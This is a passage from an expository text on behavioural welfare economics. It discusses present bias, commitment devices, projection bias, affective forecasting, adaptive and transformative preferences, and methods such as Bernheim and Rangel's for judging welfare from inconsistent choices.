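An analyst who saw only the contracts would have inferred that these members went at least twice a week, and the members may have expected to. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 48 people in a shopping centre, who predicted that they would make an average of 9.5 gym visits in the next month. Members in the club records averaged 4.17 a month. The comparison is only suggestive, because the survey respondents were not the members in the records.

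A sophisticated member might knowingly overpay for a flat fee because she is more likely to go when each visit costs nothing extra. But this doesn't explain why monthly members went an average of 2.31 full months between their last visit and the end of their membership, at a cost of $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that sophisticated members with a β of 0.8 who had stopped going would put off cancelling for an average of about five days at most. A naive member can delay much longer, because every day she expects to cancel tomorrow. With a β of 0.7, their model of naive members roughly matched the actual delays.

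Some other explanations fit less of the evidence. Forgetfulness could explain late cancellation, but not why people chose an expensive contract. If people joined when they were most enthusiastic and then lost interest, they would also cancel late, but this doesn't explain why monthly members, who had to cancel to leave, were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than annual members, who had to renew to stay. However, DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that members may have overestimated how efficiently they would get things done, which would fit the data just as well as overconfidence about self-control. Pressure from sales staff could also explain some of the findings.

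The records are stronger evidence that members overpaid for their visits than that they went too rarely. Someone who goes four times a month is better off paying $10 a visit than $17, unless the flat fee helps her go. Whether she would be better off going eight times depends on how unpleasant she finds the visits and how much they improve her health, neither of which can be inferred from her contract.

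### Separating habit from poor self-control

Heavy phone use is harder to interpret. Someone who looks at her phone for two hours a night may enjoy it, may do it out of habit, or may be unable to stop when she wants to. In *Digital Addiction* (2021, revised 2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song separated the last two explanations with an experiment on about 2,000 American adults. An app recorded how long participants used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

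In their model, a person's use in a period is x, and s is the stock of habit left by her past use. The stock changes according to:

next period's s = ρ(s + x)

The parameter ρ (0 ≤ ρ < 1) determines how much of the habit carries over. In advance, she values her use at u. When the time comes, she chooses as if it were worth u + γx, where γ is the strength of temptation. If γ is above 0, she uses her phone more than she would have chosen beforehand.

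To measure habit, Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. While they were being paid, these participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a fall of 39 per cent. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This lasting difference suggests that using the apps less had weakened the habit.

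The researchers measured self-control problems by letting 60 per cent of participants, chosen in a separate randomisation, set daily time limits on their apps. A new limit took effect the next day, so people were restricting their future use. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use, and kept using the limits into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. A person who expected to use her phone exactly as much as she wanted would have had little reason to set such limits.

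Using the two results in their model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 per cent of the total. This is more than 22 minutes because the apps are habit-forming, so an extra half-hour today makes them more tempting tomorrow. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits fade, and the participants were volunteers during the first months of the pandemic.

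*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that the overuse costs each person only about $4.62 over three weeks. The loss is small because the minutes that people would cut are the ones they value least, and most of those minutes still give them something. The payments improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people concentrated better, with no significant change in happiness or life satisfaction. The effect of self-control problems also varied widely, accounting for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent, so an analyst correcting for overuse shouldn't subtract a third from everybody's screen time.

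The brief distinguishes features people would choose in advance from features they would rather not have but use anyway. Both increase the time people spend on an app, so a company that ranks posts by engagement may promote either.

### What demand for commitment shows

App limits are one kind of commitment device, a way of restricting one's own later choices. Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, observes that present bias should create demand for such devices, but that people seldom use them. Someone who trusts ordinary choices can take this as evidence that most people are content with how they behave, since they would use the devices if they wanted to stop themselves.

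Even people with serious self-control problems may refuse to commit themselves in advance. Naive people see no need to, and sophisticated people may think that a commitment would leave them too little flexibility. Suppose a phone lock would save Maria £5 worth of lost sleep on four nights out of five, but cost her £30 on the fifth, when she needs the phone. On average, the lock would save her £4 a night and cost her £6, so she should refuse it even though she is present-biased. Laibson's model shows that the costs of commitment often outweigh the benefits people expect from it.

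Whether people use time limits also depends on how the limits are presented, as with the choice of a pension fund. Most phones and platforms offer time limits, but Allcott and colleagues report that people rarely use them, partly because they are buried in settings menus. In the experiment, surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal use. The experiment gives reason to doubt that the usual low take-up means people are content with their current use.

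High take-up of commitment contracts is also hard to interpret. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The second option could never pay more, so its only advantage was as an incentive to go. Sixty-four per cent chose it when the target was 8 visits, and 32 per cent when it was 16. But when the condition was to go *fewer* than a certain number of times, between 27 and 34 per cent still chose it over $80 outright. Carrera and colleagues report in a later version of the paper that about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less.

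Few people can have wanted to commit both to going to the gym more and to going less. Carrera and colleagues suggest that many misjudged what the contracts were worth, and found that the strength of people's self-control problems had little to do with whether they took one. Fewer people wanted the contracts to go more when the researchers told them how often they had gone in the past and that members tend to overestimate their visits. So when few people take such contracts, it may sometimes be because they know themselves better.

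Their other measure is more informative. Someone who expects to go 8 times would earn an extra $8 if the gym paid her $1 more per visit. If she would give up more than $8 for that incentive, the excess shows how much she values the change in her own behaviour. On average, participants valued this change at $1.78 to $3.00 per extra visit. The researchers estimated an average β of 0.55, but participants behaved as if they thought theirs was 0.84.

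Commitment can also leave people worse off by their own long-term standards. Carrera and colleagues estimated that people who took contracts to go to the gym more lost about $8 to $19 each on average, even after counting the long-run benefits of exercise, partly because many missed their targets and forfeited $80. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which people on low incomes chose their own savings plans and the penalties for breaking them. Fifty-five per cent broke their plans and lost money.

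### Which self speaks for the person

An analyst who can show that Maria plans one thing and does another still has to decide whether her plan or her action is the better guide to her welfare. The usual answer is her plan, because she makes it when nothing is tempting her and she can consider the evening and the morning together. In the £100 example, she also prefers waiting throughout the 30 days before the money is available. She changes her mind only when she can take it, and it is hard to see why that one day's preference should outweigh all the others.

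Counting the days on which a person holds each preference is a poor way to decide between them. The £100 would be immediate only on day 30, so the person's preferences on all the earlier days are bound to agree. The person is also no wiser when planning than when choosing. Maria may be staying up late on Sunday while she makes sensible plans for Monday night.

The economist Robert Sugden objects to favouring the plan at all. *Future Imperfect* (Le Grand, 2018) recounts his argument that paternalists judge people's decisions against those of an imaginary "inner rational agent", who has the person's preferences but never violates the axioms of rational choice. Sugden thinks psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. Rizzo and Whitman's defence of inconsistent choice leads to a similar objection. An analyst could make Maria consistent by having her wait for the £150 both times or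 take the £100 both times, so he needs to show that the patient choice is the correct one and can't simply assume it.

Long-term plans can be bad for people. Le Grand mentions a case from the political economist Mark Pennington, in which workaholics pursue their future careers at the expense of their present health and their families. An official who always sided with the long-term plan would encourage this.

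Le Grand defends some paternalism without automatically favouring a person's younger or older self. When 18-year-old Jane wants to buy cigarettes, he would have an official estimate whether smoking will give her more utility over her whole life than it takes away. The estimate could favour the young Jane or the old one. He justifies intervening on the grounds that Jane cannot imagine being 65 and ill. He sees no reason to call her discounting wrong, and finds it unclear whether present bias lowers lifetime utility.

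He also considers treating Jane now and Jane later as two people who could make a deal. The government could pay her not to smoke now and recover the money by taxing her later, on the assumption that the older Jane would have agreed. But the older Jane can't negotiate, so before writing the contract the official has to guess what better health would be worth to her, which is a judgement about her welfare.

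A better reply to Sugden is that people often favour one of their conflicting preferences themselves. They regret what they did, and some pay to stop themselves doing it again. Participants in the phone experiment gave up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits. Goodin's appeal to preferences about preferences relies on the same sort of evidence. This evidence rebuts the charge that the analyst has simply imposed his own taste for patience, but it doesn't completely settle the matter. At seven in the morning, Maria regrets her late night, but by then the fun is over and only the tiredness is left. The planner also sets her limit for tomorrow, so Sugden can say that her plan has merely been counted twice.

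Maria's judgement while she is tempted is therefore especially valuable evidence. Participants in the phone experiment could opt out of the limits permanently, and only about 4 per cent did. Inertia may explain some of this, but if most people had thought the limits were a mistake whenever an app stopped working, more would probably have opted out. If Maria still thinks at midnight that she ought to be asleep, her judgement hasn't changed and she isn't acting on it, so the analyst has good reason to discount her choice. If she sincerely defends the videos at midnight and regrets them at seven, the analyst needs to know how much she enjoyed them and how bad the morning was.

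With a β of 0.5, Maria's present bias makes her plan and her action conflict only when she is choosing between £100 and a sum of £100 to £200 a day later. She will wait the extra day for any sum above £200 and refuse to wait for any sum below £100, whether she decides today or a month ahead. In those cases there is no need to choose between her plan and her action.

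## When people cannot foresee what they will want or enjoy

Someone can follow her own judgement and still choose badly, because she misjudges what an option will be like or what she will want once she has it. This is a failure of imagination. Suppose Maria rents a flat above a nightclub. Her choice could be a poor guide to her welfare for any of four reasons:

- Missing facts: the letting agent never mentioned the club.
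- Facts she did not vividly grasp: she knew that the music went on until four, but could not picture lying awake to it.
- A wrong forecast of her own tastes: she saw the flat on a Saturday night, when she wanted company, and assumed she would want it on Tuesdays too.
- Tastes that the choice itself changed: a year in the flat turned her into someone who loves nightlife and finds her old friends dull.

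Missing facts are the easiest to deal with, because an analyst can supply them and ask again, as with the bus timetable.

More facts do little to help someone like Goodin's driver, who knows the accident figures but can't picture himself in an accident. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, mention an experiment in which people who had not put a hand in ice-cold water in the study greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Telling them the temperature would probably have helped much less than letting them feel the water for a few seconds. A tenant's decision to renew her lease above the club is therefore better evidence of her welfare than a new tenant's decision to sign, although the tenants who renew are also likely to be the ones who mind noise least.

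### Choosing a snack a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen tested whether people can allow for changes in their appetite. They offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack in a week's time, either fruit or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The researchers told them at which of these times the snack would arrive. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

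| | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose when full | 56% | 26% |

People who were hungry when they chose asked for unhealthy snacks more often, whatever time the snack was due. Hunger today doesn't make a chocolate bar any nicer next week, so the two figures in each column should have been about the same.

People partly allowed for the change in their hunger. If 78 and 26 per cent are accurate measures of what people want when hungry and when full, the true difference is 52 percentage points. Hungry people who would be full next week adjusted by 36 points, and full people who would be hungry next week adjusted by 30. Because the researchers relied on the time of day to make people hungry, late-afternoon tiredness may explain part of the result.

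Read and van Leeuwen had people choose a snack a week in advance, then let them choose again when the snacks arrived. About 70 per cent of those who had asked for fruit now took something unhealthy, while only about 5 per cent of the others switched to fruit. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to present bias, because it also happened among people who had been just as hungry, or just as full, when they first chose, and so could have judged what they would want from their appetite at the time. An analyst who looked only at how many people changed their minds could easily attribute all the switching to poor forecasting.

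### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), propose that people usually understand which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Write u(c, s) for the value of consuming c in state s, such as being full. Someone who is now in a different state, s′, predicts:

predicted value = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 a person predicts her tastes correctly, and at 1 she assumes that they won't change at all. Suppose a curry is worth £10 to Maria when she is hungry and £2 when she is full, and her α is 0.5. If she is hungry when she orders the curry but will be full when she eats it, she values it at £6. She will therefore pay £5 for it, and an analyst who infers her benefit from the purchase will put it at £5 or more, although she gets only £2.

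The mistake can be larger with things that last. Suppose a paddling pool would give Maria an average of £1 of enjoyment a day for 100 days, so it is worth £100 to her. On a hot day she would get £2 of enjoyment from it, and with an α of 0.4 she values it at £140. On a cold day, when she would get nothing from it, she values it at £60. If it costs £120, she should never buy it, but she will if she passes the shop on a hot day. She can buy the pool on any day but may not be able to return it, so undervaluing it on cold days doesn't cancel out overvaluing it on hot ones. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people with several chances to buy such goods will buy too many on average.

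Projection bias can also disrupt saving. People get used to a higher standard of living, and then need it to feel as well off as before. In the model, someone who underestimates this spends too much early on. As she gets used to spending more, she may also raise her spending above her plan and save less than she intended. Present bias can also make people save less than they planned, so an analyst can't tell from savings records alone which bias is responsible.

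Some of the evidence for the model comes from later mug experiments. In one, owners asked an average of $6.37 for a mug and buyers offered $1.85. When researchers then rewarded them for guessing the other side's price accurately, owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both sides knew that owning the mug mattered but underestimated how much. In another experiment, people who imagined owning a mug predicted they would sell it for less than they demanded once they had it.

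Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception. People seem to expect to get used to it, but tend to find it more irritating over time. If Maria took the flat expecting to soon stop noticing the club, she may have been wrong even about the direction of the change.

### Forecasting feelings

Psychologists call people's predictions of their own feelings affective forecasts. Many studies have found that people overestimate how strongly, or for how long, an event will affect them, an error called the impact bias. One explanation is that people focus on the most striking part of the event. *Using emotion to guide decisions* gives the example of someone who looks forward to watching the sun set over a beach and forgets about the sunburn and the wet, sandy clothes. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will adapt.

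People can mispredict how illness and treatment will affect their quality of life. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people who were not patients predicted that long-term dialysis would put their quality of life at 0.39, while dialysis patients reported 0.56. The two groups might use the scale differently, but Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a study that followed the same people for a year while they waited for a kidney transplant. Those who received one later reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who did not reported a higher one.

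*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argues that the usual way of measuring people's forecasts of their happiness exaggerates the error. Researchers typically ask people to predict how happy they will feel "in general" after an event, such as an election defeat. Later, they ask how happy people feel in general without mentioning the election. Levine and colleagues suspected that people took the first question to mean how they would feel when thinking about the defeat.

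The researchers tested this on 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, half the students predicted their general happiness and half predicted how happy they would be about the result. Just after the vote, the researchers asked some about their general happiness and others about their reaction to the result. In this and a similar study of exam grades, students accurately predicted their feelings about the event. They overestimated its effect only when they predicted their general feelings and later reported them without being asked about the event. Clarifying the question reduced this error.

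Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), replied that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them and miscoded some of those they included. The dispute is partly about how to classify old experiments, so new measurements are more useful. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, asked 209 people in Australia to predict each evening how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. People overestimated their positive feelings by only 2 to 3 points. They were less accurate when forecasting their negative feelings for a whole week, expecting an average of about 40 and afterwards reporting 32.

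People were worse at predicting how much one day would differ from another. When they expected to feel 10 points more positive than usual, they felt only about 3 points more positive on average. Noise in the ratings may explain some of that shortfall, but the forecasts tended to be in the right direction.

How much an analyst can infer about welfare from a choice depends on which feelings matter to that choice. If Maria buys a concert ticket, she mainly cares how she will feel while listening, and Levine and colleagues' results suggest that people predict such feelings fairly well. If she pays more rent for a flat with a view, the view's effect on her welfare depends largely on how she feels when she isn't looking at it. Her willingness to pay for the view is weaker evidence of its benefit to her, because people are more likely to overestimate how much one feature will affect how they feel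 in general.

### Wanting less after getting less

When people misjudge their future tastes, an analyst can compare their choices with what they later want. This comparison is less helpful if their circumstances have shaped what they want. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they cannot have. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because adaptation is unintended. It also differs from learning, because a fox that had tasted the grapes and disliked them would still refuse them if they came within reach.

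Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that deprived people often come to want less in this way. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to question it.

Preferences like these can pass all the earlier checks. A woman may sincerely prefer her present life to going to school, rank her other options consistently, and act on her own judgement however the choice is described. Her choice reflects her preference correctly, but the preference may be a poor guide to her welfare. An analyst who relies on it will conclude that people with the lowest hopes have the least to gain from school.

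Adapting one's preferences to new circumstances is often reasonable. A runner who loses the use of her legs and takes up painting has good reason to stop longing to run. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as a mere adaptive preference. Doing so disregards what they say about lives they know better than anyone else.

Healthy people predict that life on dialysis is worse than patients rate it. They may have failed to foresee how well patients adapt, or patients may have lowered their standards. Loewenstein and colleagues favour the first explanation. They cite research in which healthy people gave ratings closer to patients' own after thinking more carefully about adaptation, and other research in which a more precise scale widened the gap. But this doesn't settle how much adaptation should count when valuing a cure. A year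 of perfect health instead of dialysis is worth 0.44 using the patients' rating and 0.61 using the healthy people's prediction, so relying on patients' ratings makes curing them look less valuable.

An analyst can respect people without treating every preference as proof of what is good for them. He may think that a woman would be better off at school and still leave the decision to her. He can also check whether her preference changes when school becomes a real option. If she enrols once a free school opens nearby and nobody would punish her for attending, her earlier indifference was weak evidence about her welfare. If she still refuses, he has more reason to believe her, although low expectations formed over a lifetime may persist for some time after the school opens.

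### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot properly assess some options in advance, such as having a first child. A woman can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she becomes one, and becoming one may change what she cares about. She will judge her life by a mother's preferences if she has the child, but may keep preferences that favor a childless life if she doesn't.

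*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* argues that Paul misunderstands how people model future experiences, and treats it as an empirical question whether they forecast transformative experiences less accurately than other experiences. This is a fair challenge to the claim that the woman can't know what to expect. But even if she could forecast perfectly how she would feel as a mother, she still wouldn't know whether to judge that life by her current preferences or by those she would have then.

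Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* gives a numerical example of this problem. A struggling artist could go to business school, become a successful banker and acquire a banker's preferences. Voorhoeve scores each life from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), according to the preferences the man has at the time. A life scores 0.8 if he would be indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best life and a 20 per cent chance of the worst.

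As an artist, he gives his present life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3, partly because he wants to go on caring about art. As a banker, he would give the banker's life 1. An analyst could compare the two lives in several ways:

- He could judge each life by the preferences the man would have while living it. Banking then wins by 1 to 0.8, but the artist's wish not to become someone who is indifferent to art counts for nothing.
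- He could judge both lives by the artist's present preferences. Art then wins by 0.8 to 0.3, but if the man does become a banker, the analyst will be judging him by values he no longer holds.
- He could average the preferences over time. If the man spends 30 years as an artist and 10 as a banker, the analyst may conclude that evening classes in art appreciation would make the banker better off, even though he sees no value in them.

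If the man chooses art school, his choice shows only that he prefers the artist's life by an artist's standards, not that it is the better life. If he goes into banking and is later glad he did, that doesn't show banking was better either, because, like Priya with her bus pass, he might have been just as glad to have chosen art school.

Some defenders of the preference-satisfaction view think the analyst should use fully informed preferences instead. Voorhoeve, following the philosopher Richard Arneson, defines these as the preferences a person would have about her own life after long, calm deliberation, with all the relevant facts and no errors of reasoning. This standard can correct for the agent's failure to mention the nightclub and for the hunger that led someone to order a snack. It doesn't help with the artist, because Voorhoeve assumes that the artist's present and later preferences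 both meet it already. And if Paul is right, the woman can't get all the relevant information about parenthood without becoming a parent, and that experience may change the preferences she was trying to inform.

Some changes in taste don't cause this problem. Voorhoeve describes a woman who cares only about pleasure and plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by her birthday has come to prefer steak. She still judges dinners by how much pleasure they give her, so an analyst can compare them by that standard. Even when someone's deeper values change, their old and new preferences may agree about some things. The artist and the banker, for example, would probably both rather be healthy than ill.

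### Policies that change preferences

A government can change the preferences of a whole population, as can an AI system with many users. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) discusses Ljubljana, which announced in 2007 that it would close its city centre to cars. Many people opposed the plan, but approval was high once it was in place. Perhaps residents had wrongly feared that shops would close, in which case their later view was better informed. But they may also have favoured whatever arrangement was already in place, or come to value different things after living without traffic. Surveys before and after the change would then show different views, neither of them mistaken.

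To judge a smaller intervention, an analyst can look at a person's other goals. If someone always picks cake in a canteen but regrets it when she trains for a marathon, fruit may serve her goals better. The article argues that this method often fails for large policies, because a car-free city, for example, may also change how much people like being outdoors or mind a slower journey.

The article instead treats people's preferences as giving a range of values. Suppose a government considers requiring people to buy an energy-saving appliance that has an even chance of saving them €1,500 or losing them €1,000. Before the law, someone who counts losses twice as heavily as gains values the appliance at −€250. After the law, the appliance is part of her normal situation, and if she then counts gains and losses equally, she values it at €250. Her preferences don't show whether the law is good for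 her, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as a trial that measures people's well-being. The article holds that the analyst should still stay within the range, because a legitimate policy has to respect people's own values.

This approach accurately shows how much preferences leave open, but it is least helpful when values change most. The banker's life would score anywhere from 0.3 to 1, so it can't be ranked against the artist's, which scores 0.8. The limits can also preserve the effects of deprivation. If a woman's hopes are low in every situation the analyst considers, he can't credit her with a larger benefit from school than she would claim for herself.

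A policy may also shift measures of well-being that don't rely on preferences. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) points out that institutions can shape the aspirations people judge their lives against. If a school teaches girls to expect little, they may report being more satisfied without being any better off. An analyst who compares surveys from before and after a policy should therefore check whether people's circumstances improved or only their expectations fell.

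## Correcting choices for error

An analyst who finds one of these failures can still use the person's choices to judge her welfare. He can keep only the comparisons on which all her trustworthy choices agree, or model her errors and work out what she would have chosen without them. Both methods resemble Goodin's laundering of preferences, which starts from an official's reading of the person's wider preferences instead of a record of her choices.

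### Keeping the comparisons that never change

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge welfare from choices that conflict. The analyst works through four steps:

1. He records each choice together with the menu and the frame. A frame, which they call an "ancillary condition", is any feature of the situation that might affect the choice but that he doesn't treat as part of the options.
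2. He drops a choice if he has evidence that it rests on a misunderstanding.
3. He ranks X above Y if, in all the situations that remain, the person never chooses Y when X is available.
4. He gives no verdict on any other pair.

Let C(S, f) be the options she is willing to choose from menu S in frame f. The analyst ranks X above Y if, in every remaining situation whose menu contains both, Y is not in C(S, f).

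Suppose Maria values a mug at £3 when she chooses between the mug and cash, but at £7 when she already owns the mug and could sell it.

| Cash on offer | Maria as chooser | Maria as seller | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | The mug is better for her |
| £5 | Takes the cash | Keeps the mug | None |
| £8 | Takes the cash | Sells the mug | The cash is better for her |

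If a shop charges £2 for the mug, the analyst can conclude that buying it makes Maria better off. At £8 it makes her worse off, and at £5 he can't tell.

The analyst can settle the £5 case if he shows that one of the frames misled Maria. Suppose that as a chooser she read the label and knew the mug came from a factory, but as a seller she thought it was handmade. The analyst then drops her choices as a seller and concludes that £5 is better for her than the mug. If she had instead overlooked as a chooser that the mug was insulated, he would drop her choices as a chooser and conclude that the mug is better for her than £5. Without such evidence, he can say only that the mug is worth between £3 and £7 to her.

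The rule also works when preferences run in a circle. In the earlier example, Maria preferred the bus pass to cinema vouchers, the vouchers to swimming tickets, and the tickets to the pass. Suppose she takes the pass when the city offers her all three. She never chooses the vouchers when she could have the pass, or the tickets when she could have the vouchers, so the analyst can rank both of those pairs. But she took the tickets when the only alternative was the pass, and the pass when all three were available, so he can't rank that pair. The resulting ranking has no circle. This is always true if the analyst knows what she would take from the full menu, because she has to take one of the three, and that one can't rank below either of the others.

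Bernheim and Rangel prove that no rule can rank more pairs of options than theirs without overruling a choice. If an analyst says that £5 is better for Maria than the mug, he implies that she was wrong to keep it as a seller, and if he says that the mug is better, he implies that she was wrong to take the cash as a chooser. So when trustworthy choices conflict, he can't both rank every option and respect every choice. They also prove that small conflicts have little effect on the analysis. If Maria's two prices were £3 and £3.10, an analyst who ignored the difference would reach almost the same conclusions.

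"Never" is a strict standard, though. If a shopper takes the mug over 10p ninety-nine times and absent-mindedly takes the coin once, the analyst can't say which is better for her unless he can show that she wasn't paying attention that time. Bernheim and Rangel give two reasons not to go by what she usually chooses instead. First, there is no natural way to count frames, since the analyst can always invent more variations of one of them. Second, an unusual frame may be the one in which people understand their options best.

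The analyst gets more verdicts when he has seen fewer frames, because he has had fewer chances to find choices that conflict. He should therefore look for a frame that might overturn a verdict before he relies on it.

### What counts as evidence of a mistake

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim points out that this is circular. Under his proposed definition, which doesn't mention preferences, a person makes a mistake if she misunderstands her options or their consequences, despite having the information she needs, and would choose a different available option if she understood.

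His example is Norma, who has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas, so she takes it. If she would choose apples over pears with the boxes open, she has made a mistake. If she would choose pears, she has picked the right box for the wrong reason, and the analyst has nothing to correct.

Bernheim and Rangel accept several kinds of evidence that someone has misunderstood:

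- Answers to factual questions. The analyst can ask Norma what she thinks is in the boxes.
- Tests of relevant knowledge. Someone who doesn't understand compound interest will probably misjudge what her savings will grow to.
- Evidence about attention and memory. Eye-tracking might show that people seldom read to the bottom of a long list.
- Evidence about the senses or the brain. If someone chooses differently when part of the description is in writing, and the room was dark, the analyst should trust the choice she made when she heard everything.

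People can misunderstand a situation in this sense even when they know the relevant facts. American visitors to Britain know that traffic comes from the right, but they sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, and nobody supposes that they prefer the risk.

Bernheim and Rangel apply the same reasoning to addiction. They cite neuroscience suggesting that addictive drugs disrupt the brain system that learns which cues predict a reward, so an addict who sees those cues chooses based on a faulty forecast of the reward. They would disregard these choices when judging her welfare and rely on ones she makes in advance, away from the cues. Goodin reached a similar conclusion from smokers' failed attempts to quit, but this argument requires evidence about how the person was choosing.

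Bernheim doesn't think the case for correcting choices extends to everyone who abandons a plan. Suppose Maria takes £100 today over £150 tomorrow, although a month ahead she would have chosen to wait. She understands both offers each time. Bernheim and Rangel treat the date of the choice as a frame and don't favour either choice, because someone could argue that she was too detached a month ahead as easily as that she was too tempted on the day. Asking her in advance which choice should count doesn't help either, since her answer is another choice made well before she can have the money.

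This seems too cautious when Maria thinks at midnight that she ought to be asleep. But Bernheim and Rangel mention in a note that impairments which stop people from doing what they want may also be relevant. An analyst with good evidence of Maria's judgement at midnight could discount her choice to keep watching on that ground. Bernheim would not accept regret the next morning as enough, because he thinks that relying on it arbitrarily favours the later point of view.

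When the evidence for a mistake is weak, the analyst can do the calculation twice, once with the doubtful choices and once without them. If a policy comes out well both times, he doesn't need to decide whether those choices were mistakes. If it comes out well only once, he can at least tell the official that the answer depends on whether they were.

### Choices that agree but still mislead

Even if all the choices agree, an analyst can draw the wrong conclusion about welfare from them. Bernheim assumes that people are trying to benefit themselves when they choose. The mother who takes on harm to spare her child is trying to benefit her child, so an analyst who followed the four steps would conclude that the harm was good for her.

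People can also care about the act of choosing. Bernheim and Rangel have to leave it out of the options, because an official uses Maria's choices to learn what to provide when he chooses for her. He can give her a red car, but not a car that she chose. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives an example of what this can miss. A man who has to divide a prize with a partner always splits it equally, because he would feel guilty if he kept it all. He might be happiest if somebody else gave him the whole prize, since he would then have the money without the guilt. His choices can't reveal this, because he would feel just as guilty if he chose to let somebody else decide in his favour.

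### Modelling the error

Many economists also want a verdict on the £5 mug, and they try to reach one through preference purification. They assume that a person has a consistent latent preference that her errors obscure, and they reconstruct it from her choices. An analyst models how she would choose without error and how errors distort her choices. He fits both models to her actual choices, removes the distortion, and judges her welfare by the preference that remains.

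Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a method that Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker developed for professionals who must decide on a client's behalf. For example, a doctor might have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about medical risks. Ideally the doctor would ask her to reconsider any answers that conflicted, but she can't reply. Bleichrodt and his co-authors assume that she ought to weigh each outcome by its probability, but that she misjudges probabilities and gives losses extra weight. They estimate both distortions from her survey answers and remove them.

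For simplicity, suppose the patient distorts only probabilities. The doctor wants to know how good life with her present condition is, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. She said in the survey that living with it was exactly as good as an operation with a 90 per cent chance of full health and a 10 per cent chance of death. If he takes her answer at face value, her condition scores 0.9. But if the model indicates that she treats a 90 per cent chance as though it were 70 per cent, her condition scores 0.7.

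The doctor can offer the patient an operation with an 80 per cent chance of success. She would refuse it, because she said she would need a 90 per cent chance before the operation was even as good as living with her condition. If the doctor corrects her answer for error, the value of her condition falls below the operation's score of 0.8, and he should operate. If she misjudged the odds, the correction may get her the treatment that suits her best. But if she understood them and was especially afraid of dying on the operating table, the doctor is overriding her attitude to her own death because it counts as a bias in the model.

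The same problem arises with the mug. One economist may assume that owners exaggerate the loss, so Maria's latent value is £3 and she multiplies it by 7/3 when she sells. Another may assume that choosers pay too little attention to the mug, so her latent value is £7 and she multiplies it by 3/7 when she chooses. Both models fit her choices perfectly. Infante and colleagues make the same point about the prices in the original experiment.

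More data on people's choices would not necessarily help. Bernheim imagines that everyone agrees on a model in which each option has two scores, s and u, and people pick the option with the highest s from those whose u is above some threshold. Norman thinks that u measures how good an option is and s how noticeable it is, so people pick the most noticeable option that is good enough. Norma thinks that s measures how good an option is and u how noticeable it is, so people pick the best of the options they notice. Norman and Norma predict the same choices but disagree about which ones leave people well off. To decide between them, an analyst would need other evidence, such as what people pay attention to.

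### Joe and the cake

Infante and colleagues also doubt that there is always a latent preference to find. They discuss a cafeteria example from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who favour arranging choices to steer people towards what is best for them "as judged by themselves". A customer named Joe takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter, and would pay slightly more for it. The director wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's latent preference, which on Sunstein and Thaler's account is what he would choose with full attention and information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

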